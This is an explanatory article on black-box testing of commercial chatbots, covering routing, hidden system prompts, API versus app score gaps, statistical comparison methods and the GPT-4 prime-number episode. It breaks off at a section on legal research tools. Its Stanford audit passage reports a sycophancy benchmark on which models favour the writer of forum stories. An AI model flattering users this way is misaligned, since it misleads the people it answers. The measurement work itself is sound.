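# Black-box evaluation of commercial AI systems: what output comparisons can and cannot show about design

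## What an outside tester measures: a model inside a larger system

In black-box evaluation, a tester studies an AI system from the outside by sending it questions and drawing conclusions from the answers. Researchers, journalists, regulators and customers mostly examine commercial AI this way because most of it is closed, meaning that the company keeps the inner workings private. Familiar examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. At the core of each is a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that training has tuned to predict text. The company builds this model into a larger system, the whole product, which also includes hidden instructions, web search, safety filters and a screen that displays the answers.

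A comparison may reliably show that one chatbot does better than another on arithmetic and worse on recent news. A bigger network or more mathematics in the training data might explain the difference, but that is a separate claim about decisions the company made, and quite different decisions could have led to the same answers. Part of the difficulty is that a tester can rarely question the model by itself.

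### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn depends on how much access the company gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) provides the standard terms. With black-box access, a tester can design inputs, send them and analyze the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or the activity of some internal units. White-box access covers the whole network, including its weights, its activations (the values its units take while it processes an input) and its gradients (how the output would change if each weight changed slightly). It also lets the tester fine-tune (further train) the network. De facto white-box access lets a tester run any process on the network through an intermediary without being able to copy it.

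Outside-the-box access means access to information surrounding the network, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. Someone could have all of this and still be unable to run the model.

By these definitions, a service that returns probabilities along with its text gives grey-box access. An output-only comparison is narrower because it uses only the text of the answers. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit. But as Casper and colleagues point out, a black-box tester cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example by removing the input and output filters and examining the rest.

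### Four groups of design choices

A tester might hope to infer four kinds of things about a system. Architecture covers how many parameters the network has, how they connect and whether it uses all of them for every word. Training data is the text and other material the network learned from. Training method is how the company used that material, including post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers people. Deployment covers everything the company decides once the network exists, such as hidden instructions, tools, filters and which customers get which model.

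Deployment can affect what a tester measures more than architecture, data or training does. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted security organizations, and stated that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, with the safeguards set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. A tester who gave such tasks to both products without having read the announcement would see an enormous gap in skill and might well attribute it to extra training on security, even though the architecture, data and training were identical. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both launched on November 9, 2026, also offer the same capabilities as each other, with Mythos open only to verified organizations.

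### One question's path through a chatbot

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that his knee has been swollen since a fall two weeks ago and asks whether he needs a doctor.

The service first chooses which model answers the question, and that choice depends on the user's account. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in late November 2026 paying users who picked GPT-6 got GPT-6 Sol at most settings, while free users got GPT-5.6 Luna. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 7 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users. The rollout may have changed or one page may have been out of date, and an outsider cannot tell which. The model can also change over time, because the menu entry "Latest" switches to newer models as they arrive. A user who reaches a usage limit may be switched to another model mid-conversation, which is a problem for testers because they are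 the most likely to send hundreds of questions in a row.

Routing, the automatic choice of a model for each request, has kept changing. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was several models behind a router. A month later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that emotional or sensitive messages could go to a different model, one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the switch between a quick and a reasoning model with a single model for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). In October, OpenAI still reserved the right to switch models automatically for safety. An outside tester can therefore set the plan, the menu entry and the thinking level, but can only guess which model is behind the label and cannot see whether the account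 is in a hidden experiment.

Next the system puts the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that users normally never see, in front of the man's question. Anthropic is unusually open and publishes the prompts for its apps. But its *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which developers send requests. The software developer Simon Willison, who compares the published versions, found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the prompt for Fable 5.1 had gained a long section forbidding song lyrics and an instruction to answer briefly. A tester who saw Fable 5.1 refuse more lyrics than Fable 5 in the app might conclude that Anthropic had retrained the model, when the new prompt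 could have caused the change. Willison also found that the model could recite rules for ending abusive conversations that appear nowhere in the published text. When asked, the model attributed them to extra blocks for particular tools and features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though this one fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version. The tester can switch off memory and custom instructions, but can only guess at the rest of the hidden text.

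The system selects when to use search and other tools. In *Challenges of Auditing*, a Duke University study, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 real patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the API, three times each. With web search on, two answers to the same question through the same route shared only about 17 to 18% of their cited pages. The overlap between ChatGPT and API answers was lower, at 10.9%. The researchers also selected ChatGPT Health, a special mode for medical questions, by hand for all 50 questions. It activated for 42, and the other eight concerned somebody else's health. The mode would probably activate for a man asking about his own knee, but might not if his daughter asked for him. A tester can often turn search off and can see citations when it is on, but cannot see the rule that triggers a tool.

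The model itself receives the question only at this point. The tester knows the model's public name but not exactly which model is running, because one name can cover several checkpoints, which are saved states of a network at different points in its training. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chat interfaces, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note that many updates happen silently, so even a named model can keep changing. Some statistical tests can detect a swapped model, but an ordinary comparison of answers does not include them.

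The network builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives a score to every possible next token, the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the process repeats. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. *T* is the temperature. When it is close to zero, the software nearly always draws the top-scoring token, and higher values make lower-scoring tokens more likely. A second setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 0.9. Developers can set these numbers through many APIs. A tester using a chat window can only guess at them, and has to ask the same question several times to find out how much the answers vary.

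Filters may act before or after the model runs. When the classifiers on Fable 5 (separate AI systems that look for misuse) detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and reported that it happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In a test made up of biology questions, the share would be far higher, and the scores would partly reflect Opus's answers. OpenAI also describes real-time checks that occasionally catch legitimate requests. If a company gives no notice, a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

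The last part of the system is the display. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to select automatically between plain text, diagrams and interactive elements. Copying an answer can also alter it. In the Duke study, ChatGPT's copy button left out a short preamble that users of GPT-5.4 saw on screen, so the researchers had to select the text by hand.

### Does the API give the bare model?

Most evaluators use the API rather than the chat window because it is faster and cheaper and lets them choose the instructions. It also appears to give them the model without the surrounding product, though it is uncertain how far it does.

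The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for the one they prefer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes on 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. It reaches these models through APIs. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who describe the site in *compar:IA*, say that for proprietary models they cannot verify whether a response comes from the language model alone or also involves preprocessing, post-processing, routing or tools.

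They also report problems with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some outside companies that host these models may quantize them, storing each parameter at lower precision to save memory, without disclosing it. For a time, the site also ran open-weight models with no system prompt, while proprietary models typically came with default instructions. This difference may have reduced the open models' votes, and a visitor could have mistaken the effect of missing instructions for a weaker network.

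### The Stanford audit

The most careful comparison of API and chat window answers is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers sent identical prompts both ways and scored the answers by the same procedure. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes.

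The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with agreed answers. Six cover general ability, including school mathematics, science exams and common sense. For these, the team used a reduced set of 858 items instead of the original 28,659. The other three test social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. The sycophancy test, AITA, uses stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It pairs each story with a version that reverses who is at fault and measures how often a model's answers favor the writer both times. The team sent every question five times for each combination of system and route, between March 6 and May 24, 2026.

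The researchers gave accounts for the same provider the same subscription and settings, turned personalization off, and used a new browser profile for each run. Software held the requests until every session was ready, then released them within seconds of each other so that an update partway through could not favor one side. The researchers turned tools off in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not do this in Gemini, so they added a sentence asking it not to search. The main text says each question had a new chat, but an appendix says the researchers sent the 200 bias questions in sequence within a session, with earlier ones still in the conversation. This probably made little difference, because a rerun with separate requests gave almost the same scores (83.1% against 84.0% for Haiku, 93.7% against 93.9% for GPT 5.3 Instant).

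Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the chat interface, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Results were also less consistent in the chat interface, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

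The gap between the API and the app varied widely by benchmark. The two routes scored almost the same on the science exam questions, but the API scored almost 12 points higher on the sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app. Without that test, the plain average of the benchmark gaps falls from about 3.5 points to 2.4. GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in the app on three benchmarks. A difference that changes in size or direction with the type of question is called an interaction. This one appeared between two routes to nominally the same model, although people often attribute such patterns to architecture or training data.

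The systems' rankings also changed. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where the systems' scores were far apart, and 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects where all the scores were within a few points of each other.

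Wang and colleagues compare the gap between the API and the chat window with the gap between two model versions. Through the API alone, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning off differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring direction. GPT 5.4 Thinking differed by 5.0 between the API and the chat window. The paper's abstract likens a change of route to downgrading a full model version, which goes a bit far. With reasoning off, the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks and 1.3 points lower overall, so downgrading would have raised the average. The two comparisons also use different reasoning settings. And the 5.0 is largely due to a 19-point gap on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Without that benchmark, the gap is 3.3 points between routes and about 4.0 between versions. Agreement between runs on WinoGrande also fell to 77.5%, and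 the team collected all of that data on March 8, three days after the date in the API model's name, so the product may have been unstable that week. Still, the two gaps are similar in size, and anyone who tests one version in an app and another through an API can't tell how much of the difference comes from the version and how much from the route.

### Trying to close the gap

Testers could keep using the API if the right settings made it behave like the chat interface. To test this, the team added publicly circulating system prompts to the start of API requests for five of the systems. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat interface's level, but the accuracy gap remained. The paper reports a mean absolute gap of 6.5 points before the change and 6.4 after. Averaging the individual gaps in its appendix gives smaller values, 3.8 before and 4.2 after, but the prompts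 don't close the gap by that measure either.

The system prompt may still contribute to the differences. Adding the circulated prompt text lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score from 88.3% to 63.0% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which the real product scored 91.3%. Gemini Fast's score on the sycophancy test fell from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the app's 66.8%. Instructions can clearly change scores by a lot, but the circulated texts, which may be incomplete or out of date, did not reproduce the effect of the real ones.

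Varying temperature and top-p made no significant difference in any of eight trials, which covered four models on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and the bias test. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight trials, by 2.2 points. Nobody tested these settings on WinoGrande or the sycophancy test, where the gaps were biggest.

An appendix to the audit divides the path from question to answer into nine layers. The table shows how the audit handled each layer and what could still have differed.

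| Layer | Treatment in the audit | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Controlled: identical plain text | Nothing |
| Account and routing | Partly controlled: same plan, several accounts | Hidden experiments and routing |
| User context | Controlled: personalization off, new profiles | Signals such as browser fingerprints |
| Provider's instructions | Tested with circulated prompts | The real prompt |
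| Sampling and reasoning | Tested on two benchmarks | Effects on the other seven |
| Serving software | Requests synchronized, otherwise unobservable | Batching, caching, separate machines |
| Model weights | Unobservable: closest API name used | The checkpoint itself |
| Tools | Controlled: off, or a no-search request for Gemini | Searches despite the request |
| Output processing | Controlled: both sides reduced to plain text | Filters acting earlier |

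The row for model weights describes the most serious problem. If OpenAI or Google serves one checkpoint in the app and another through the API, part of the gap comes from the models rather than the wrapping. Wang and colleagues call this a central limitation and don't attribute the gap to any one layer, even with matched prompts, matched timing and around 100,000 scored answers.

A correction factor would not make API results reliable either, because the gap between the API and the chat product changes from one model version to the next. In the Duke study, GPT-5.3 wrote longer answers in ChatGPT than through the API (377 words against 268), in simpler language and with more headings and lists. It asked a follow-up question or offered more help in 98% of ChatGPT answers, against 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4, most of these differences reversed. The ChatGPT answers were harder to read and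 less formatted, and 67% invited the user to continue, against 99% through the API. The medical content changed much less than the style. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave personality questionnaires to seven models through both chat interfaces and APIs, also found a difference, with lower hostility scores through the API.

### How to word a result

Claims about test results should therefore specify what was tested, even if that makes the sentences long. The Stanford data support something like the claim that on March 8, 2026, ChatGPT with GPT 5.4 Thinking selected, on Enterprise accounts with tools and personalization off, answered 75.0% of 133 WinoGrande items correctly over five runs, while the API model gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 answered 94.0%. They do not support the claim that "GPT 5.4 is bad at pronouns," because that is a claim about a network.

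A test report should include the plan, settings and date, because a product's name may not identify the model tested. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* page warns that the model behind the "Instant" label can change as new ones roll out. Even a name with a version number can cover a change, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, and kept the name. Three days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged, so any new test of "GPT-4o" after that had to use the API.

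## How to measure differences between question types

After establishing which product answered, on which plan and on which day, a tester still has to score the answers. Most comparisons use one score per system, the share of all questions it answered correctly, but this score is a poor guide to how two systems differ.

In an invented example, a tester gives chatbots A and B 100 questions of each of four types, each defined before testing by a shared feature. Recall questions ask for an established fact, and calculation questions need arithmetic. False-premise questions assume something untrue, such as why a country left a treaty it never signed, and a correct answer points out the mistake. Recent-events questions concern the past few weeks. A correctly answers 90 recall, 80 calculation, 70 false-premise and 60 recent-events questions, while B scores 80, 90, 50 and 80. Both average 75, but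 A scores 20 points higher on false-premise questions and B scores 20 points higher on recent events.

The tie also depends on how many questions of each type the tester asked. A would have won by 77.5 to 67.5 if the tester had asked 200 false-premise questions and none about recent events. B would have won by 82.5 to 72.5 if all 200 had been about recent events and none had contained false premises.

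### The interaction model

A short formula separates a system's general level from its particular strengths:

logit P(correct) = system ability + question easiness + interaction of system and question type

P(correct) is the probability that a given system answers a given question correctly. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% about 1.39 and 90% about 2.20. Because logits have no upper or lower limit, the terms can add up to any number without implying a probability above 100%.

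System ability is one number per system and measures its general level on the whole test. Question easiness is one number per question and applies equally to every system. The interaction is one number for each pairing of a system with a question type, and measures how much better or worse the system does on that type than expected from its ability and the questions' easiness. By convention, the interactions add up to zero across types for each system, and across systems for each type. Otherwise an analyst could add a constant to a system's ability, subtract the same constant from all of that system's interactions, and get the same predictions. An interaction is therefore relative to the other systems and types in the test.

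With one average easiness per type, A's ability is 1.21 and B's is 1.24, which are almost the same. A's interactions are +0.42 for recall, −0.39 for calculation, +0.44 for false premises and −0.47 for recent events. B's interactions are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

Without the interaction term, the formula is the Rasch model, which educational testers have long used to place pupils and exam questions on one scale. Testers also look for differential item functioning, which occurs when pupils of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. An arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen cricket, even if their arithmetic is just as good. The interaction term applies the same idea, with systems in place of groups of pupils and question types in place of single questions. When a question is flagged,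 testers examine it more closely, because the statistic does not identify the cause.

The effect can be large in AI tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared questions in English with their translations. An average of 48.3% of the questions functioned differently in translation on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% did on MMLU, the test of academic subjects. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

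Some researchers doubt that the ability term measures a real trait. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a benchmark can rank models that companies have fine-tuned to different degrees on different data, but may not measure the same thing in each. If so, "ability" is best read as a summary of performance on a particular mix of questions. The interactions also depend on that mix, but the raw gap on each question type does not.

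In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which applied generalized linear mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models treat question easiness as a random draw from a wider population of questions. NIST considers this family of models one promising approach among several. Wang and colleagues used a related linear model in their audit of APIs and chat windows.

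### How big a gap has to be

A different set of 100 recall questions would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. For a share *p* of *n* questions answered correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3.0 points for A and 4.0 for B on recall. If each system had received its own independent sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the gap between A and B would be √(3.0² + 4.0²) = 5.0 points.

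| Question type | A | B | Gap (A − B) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 | 80 | +10 | 5.0 | +2.0 | +0.81 |
| Calculation | 80 | 90 | −10 | 5.0 | −2.0 | −0.81 |
| False premises | 70 | 50 | +20 | 6.8 | +2.9 | +0.85 |
| Recent events | 60 | 80 | −20 | 6.3 | −3.2 | −0.98 |

Analysts commonly call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. All four gaps exceed this threshold, the 10-point gaps only barely. But if A and B were equal on every question type, at least one of the four gaps would still exceed it about 19% of the time. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 2.5 standard errors. A gap then has to reach 12.5 points on recall or calculation, 16.9 on false premises and 15.8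 on recent events, so only the 20-point gaps remain significant.

Other corrections are less strict. Wang and colleagues, who tested 63 combinations of system and benchmark, used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With that method, all four gaps here would be significant in percentage points, but only the 20-point gaps would be significant in log-odds. When a finding depends on choices like these, the tester should collect more data before reporting it.

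A single test can also check whether the gap is the same for all four types. It takes each gap's squared distance from their common average, divides it by that gap's squared standard error, and adds up the results. The total here is 26.7. If the gap were the same for all four types, the total would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. The evidence that A and B have different profiles is much stronger than the evidence for either 10-point gap.

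These formulas assume that averages over many questions follow a bell curve, which is less reliable when a tester splits a benchmark into small parts. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for a single score, the Wilson interval. For A's 90% on recall, the Wilson interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5% instead of 84.1% to 95.9%. An error of that size might change whether a 10-point gap is statistically significant, but it would not change the result for the 20-point gaps.

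Similar questions are a bigger problem. Testers often produce 100 questions by filling each of ten templates with ten sets of names and numbers. Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small open-weight model on school mathematics. The standard deviation of scores on 100 questions was 2.7 points when each question came from its own template and 9.2 points when all came from ten templates. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between questions that share one. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74, which gives a multiplier of 2.8. If the gaps between A and B were as strongly correlated within templates as those scores, the standard error on false premises would rise from 6.8 to about 19 points, and a 20-point gap would be weak evidence of a real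 difference.

### Pairing and repeated runs

The calculation so far ignores that both systems answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and comparing the systems question by question cancels that shared variation. In Miller's notation, the standard error of the gap becomes √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r*·SE_A·SE_B), where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' results.

Suppose that on the recall questions, both systems are right on 79, only A is right on 11, only B is right on 1, and neither is right on 9. The totals are still 90 and 80, but the correlation is 0.58 and the standard error falls from 5.0 to 3.3 points. The 10-point gap is now three standard errors and remains significant after the correction, with no extra questions. This calculation requires the results for each question, which many published comparisons leave out.

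With one run per question, a tester cannot tell whether a wrong answer is a consistent failure or chance. Repeated runs reduce this random variation, but not the variation that comes from which questions the tester happened to choose. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Five runs of 100 questions are therefore not equivalent to one run of 500 different questions.

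The gain from repeated runs is often smaller. In the Stanford audit, two runs of the chat windows agreed 94.8% of the time. If A and B were that consistent, five runs would cut the standard error on recall only from 5.0 to about 4.6 points, much less than pairing did in the example above.

How much reruns help also depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no error to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so enough reruns can make that estimate as precise as the tester likes. The claim "A handles false premises better than B" is about generalized accuracy, so testing it requires more questions.

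Reruns can also reveal differences that don't appear in average scores. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83% each. One asked questions about small tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get a given table question right in every run or wrong in every run, but their answers about a given argument more often switched between right and wrong.

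### Percentages or log-odds

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is twice as large in percentage points as a rise from 90% to 95%, but it is smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75). The first rise removes a fifth of the errors, and the second removes half. Both scales are valid. Percentages are the right scale for estimating how many more questions will get a correct answer, while log-odds may be better for comparing improvements at different levels of difficulty.

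The choice of scale can reverse a finding that a system is especially good at hard questions. If one system beats another by 60% to 50% on hard questions and by 95% to 90% on easy ones, its advantage is larger on the hard questions in percentage points but larger on the easy ones in log-odds. In the main example, A's 10-point lead on recall and its 20-point lead on false premises are nearly equal in log-odds (0.81 and 0.85). Which system leads on each question type stays the same on any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones, so A still leads on two types and B on the other two.

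The scoring rule also affects how large a gap appears. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave three models 615 questions from business school cases and graded each answer against a checklist. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6%, a gap of 6.8 points. When an answer had to meet every checklist item to count, the same answers scored 49.6% and 32.0%, a gap of 17.6 points. The gap grows by a factor of 2.6 in percentage points but only 1.4 in log-odds, from 0.54 to 0.74. Much of the apparent widening comes from the scores moving away from the top of the percentage scale.

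### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023, a test that left out one question type misled many people. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, but the test included no composite numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and this result seemed to confirm it.

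But every number on the test was prime, so a system that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so its last digit would not show that it was composite. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that neither version could test whether a number was prime. In its written reasoning, the March version often listed the divisors to try and then gave an answer without trying them.

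A later version of the study by Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell between March and June, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June model classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but its two figures, 49.9 and 48.8, add up to 98.7). It was right on nearly every composite and on 2.4% of the primes, the same share of primes as in the earlier version of the study. If the March model's accuracy on primes also stayed the same, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites. In that case, accuracy fell by 95 points on primes and rose by about 29 on composites.

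The 84% also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion was too sweeping, because a system that always answers "prime" gets 50% on a balanced test. The March version probably scored higher because many of the composites were easy. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and about 19 in 20 have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left those numbers out. The March version could reject 16,450 because it ends in 0, so it had some skill, if only on easy composites.

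The June version may not have lost that skill. Its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a capability, something a model can do, from behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The data show a large change in behavior, but a different prompt might have brought the skill back. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor listed this sensitivity to prompts among three hard problems in testing language models. The other two were construct validity (whether a test measures what its name suggests) and contamination (test questions appearing in the training data).

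### Other sources of false patterns

When one type of question is harder than another, a system that is better at hard questions can look as if it is better at that type. In the example, A and B average 85% on recall and 60% on false premises, so the false-premise questions are harder. If A is better at hard questions of every kind, this test will make it look especially good at spotting false premises. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes the same confusion when researchers score a model on part of a benchmark. Qiu found this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. For a typical system, the project a task came from accounted for 3.4% of the variation in results, but only 1.2% once Qiu allowed for the difficulty of the tasks.

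A tester can reduce this problem by matching the question types on difficulty, preferably measured by other systems' results. Human judgment is an unreliable substitute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models.

If both systems get nearly every recall question right, a ceiling effect prevents the test from showing which knows more. The standard formula also understates the uncertainty, because it gives a standard error of zero for a system with 100 correct answers out of 100. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 96.3% to 100%, which better reflects what 100 questions can establish.

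A tester who keeps dividing the same answers by topic, length, country, tone and so on will usually find a gap between types eventually, even if it is only chance. With 20 independent groupings, a 5% significance threshold and no real differences, the probability of at least one "significant" gap is 64%. The tester should therefore write down the types and the analysis before collecting any answers. Types found afterward can still serve as hypotheses to test on new questions.

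Graders can create an interaction between system and question type by favoring one system's style on one type of question. The 2023 study of GPT-4 also included programming tasks, and its main score counted an answer as correct only if the whole response ran as code and passed a set of tests. GPT-4's June version more often put explanatory text around its programs, which lowered its score even when the program itself was correct. The later version of the study also scored the programs with that text removed.

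Hiding the systems' names from human graders helps, as does checking automatic graders against people. For some of their business questions, Patel and colleagues had three trained annotators write their own checklists and grade the answers before seeing any automatic score. In the Stanford audit, people reviewed 1,280 automatically graded answers and agreed with 98.7% of the grades. But for most benchmarks, they reviewed only answers that the software had marked wrong or could not read, so they would have missed any wrong answers it had accepted.

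### Minimal pairs

Even with careful matching, two question types differ in many ways. False-premise questions may be longer than recall questions or concern more obscure subjects. A minimal pair avoids much of this problem by using two questions that differ in only one feature. For example, "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" has an answer, 1911. Replacing "Chemistry" with "Literature" gives the question a false premise and leaves everything else the same.

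The method comes from linguistics. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces its systematic use on language models to Marvin and Linzen (2018), who used pairs of sentences to test grammar such as subject-verb agreement. BLiMP, a 2020 collection, has 67,000 pairs. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Testers who see only a model's outputs don't have these probabilities, so they grade the two answers instead.

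Suppose the tester also writes a true-premise version of each of the 100 false-premise questions. If A gets 70 of these right and B gets 50, the same scores as on the false-premise questions, then the false premises did not change either system's score, and A's 20-point lead must come from something else, perhaps the subject matter. If both get 90 right, the false premises lowered A's score by 20 points and B's by 40. Only the second result supports the claim that A handles false premises better.

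This method is less precise because it estimates a difference between two differences. With scores of 90% on the twins, the standard error would be 8.0 points if all four samples were independent, compared with 6.8 for the simple gap. Analyzing the answers pair by pair can recover some of the lost precision. Testers also tend to produce pairs from templates, which reintroduces the clustering that Qiu measured.

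A pair may also differ in more ways than its designer intended, or have the wrong answer key. Benchmark makers therefore ask people to check their pairs, and some would like to use language models instead, because they are cheaper. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that a benchmark becomes easier when its pairs are checked by language models, the same kind of system it is meant to test.

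Question pairs that differ only in the year, such as who won a certain tournament in 2019 and in 2026, could confirm that system A has trouble with recent events, but they wouldn't show why system B does better. B might have web search, newer training data or some other advantage.

### Reporting a comparison

The most detailed reporting rules for chatbot tests come from medicine. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. Its checklist has 12 items and 39 subitems, and drew on a survey of 531 people and a panel of 48. According to the checklist, researchers should state the chatbot's exact version and last update, how they accessed it, the day and place of the queries, and whether each prompt had its own session. They should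 also publish the prompts and all the answers, say how they chose the sample size, and report whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading.

CHART covers only how to report studies of health advice, not how to judge their quality. None of its subitems mentions question types or corrections for multiple tests, but the study protocol it calls for would be a good place to specify both in advance. NIST is also preparing general guidance on automated benchmark tests, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes as having three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

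Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of independent groups, the standard error of each score, and the paired gaps with their standard errors and correlations. Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of questions beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap on recall after correcting for four tests, the tester in the example would need about 280 recall questions with independent samples, or about 125 with pairing at the correlation assumed earlier.

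## What comparisons of commercial systems have found, by question type

A study of AI tools for lawyers defined its question types in advance, reported results for each type and had experts check every answer. Few published comparisons do all three. The study also tested a claim by the companies selling the tools that one design feature would stop the tools from giving made-up information.

### Legal research tools

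*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products in the spring of 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from LexisNexis's main rival, Thomson Reuters. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, with no documents to consult.

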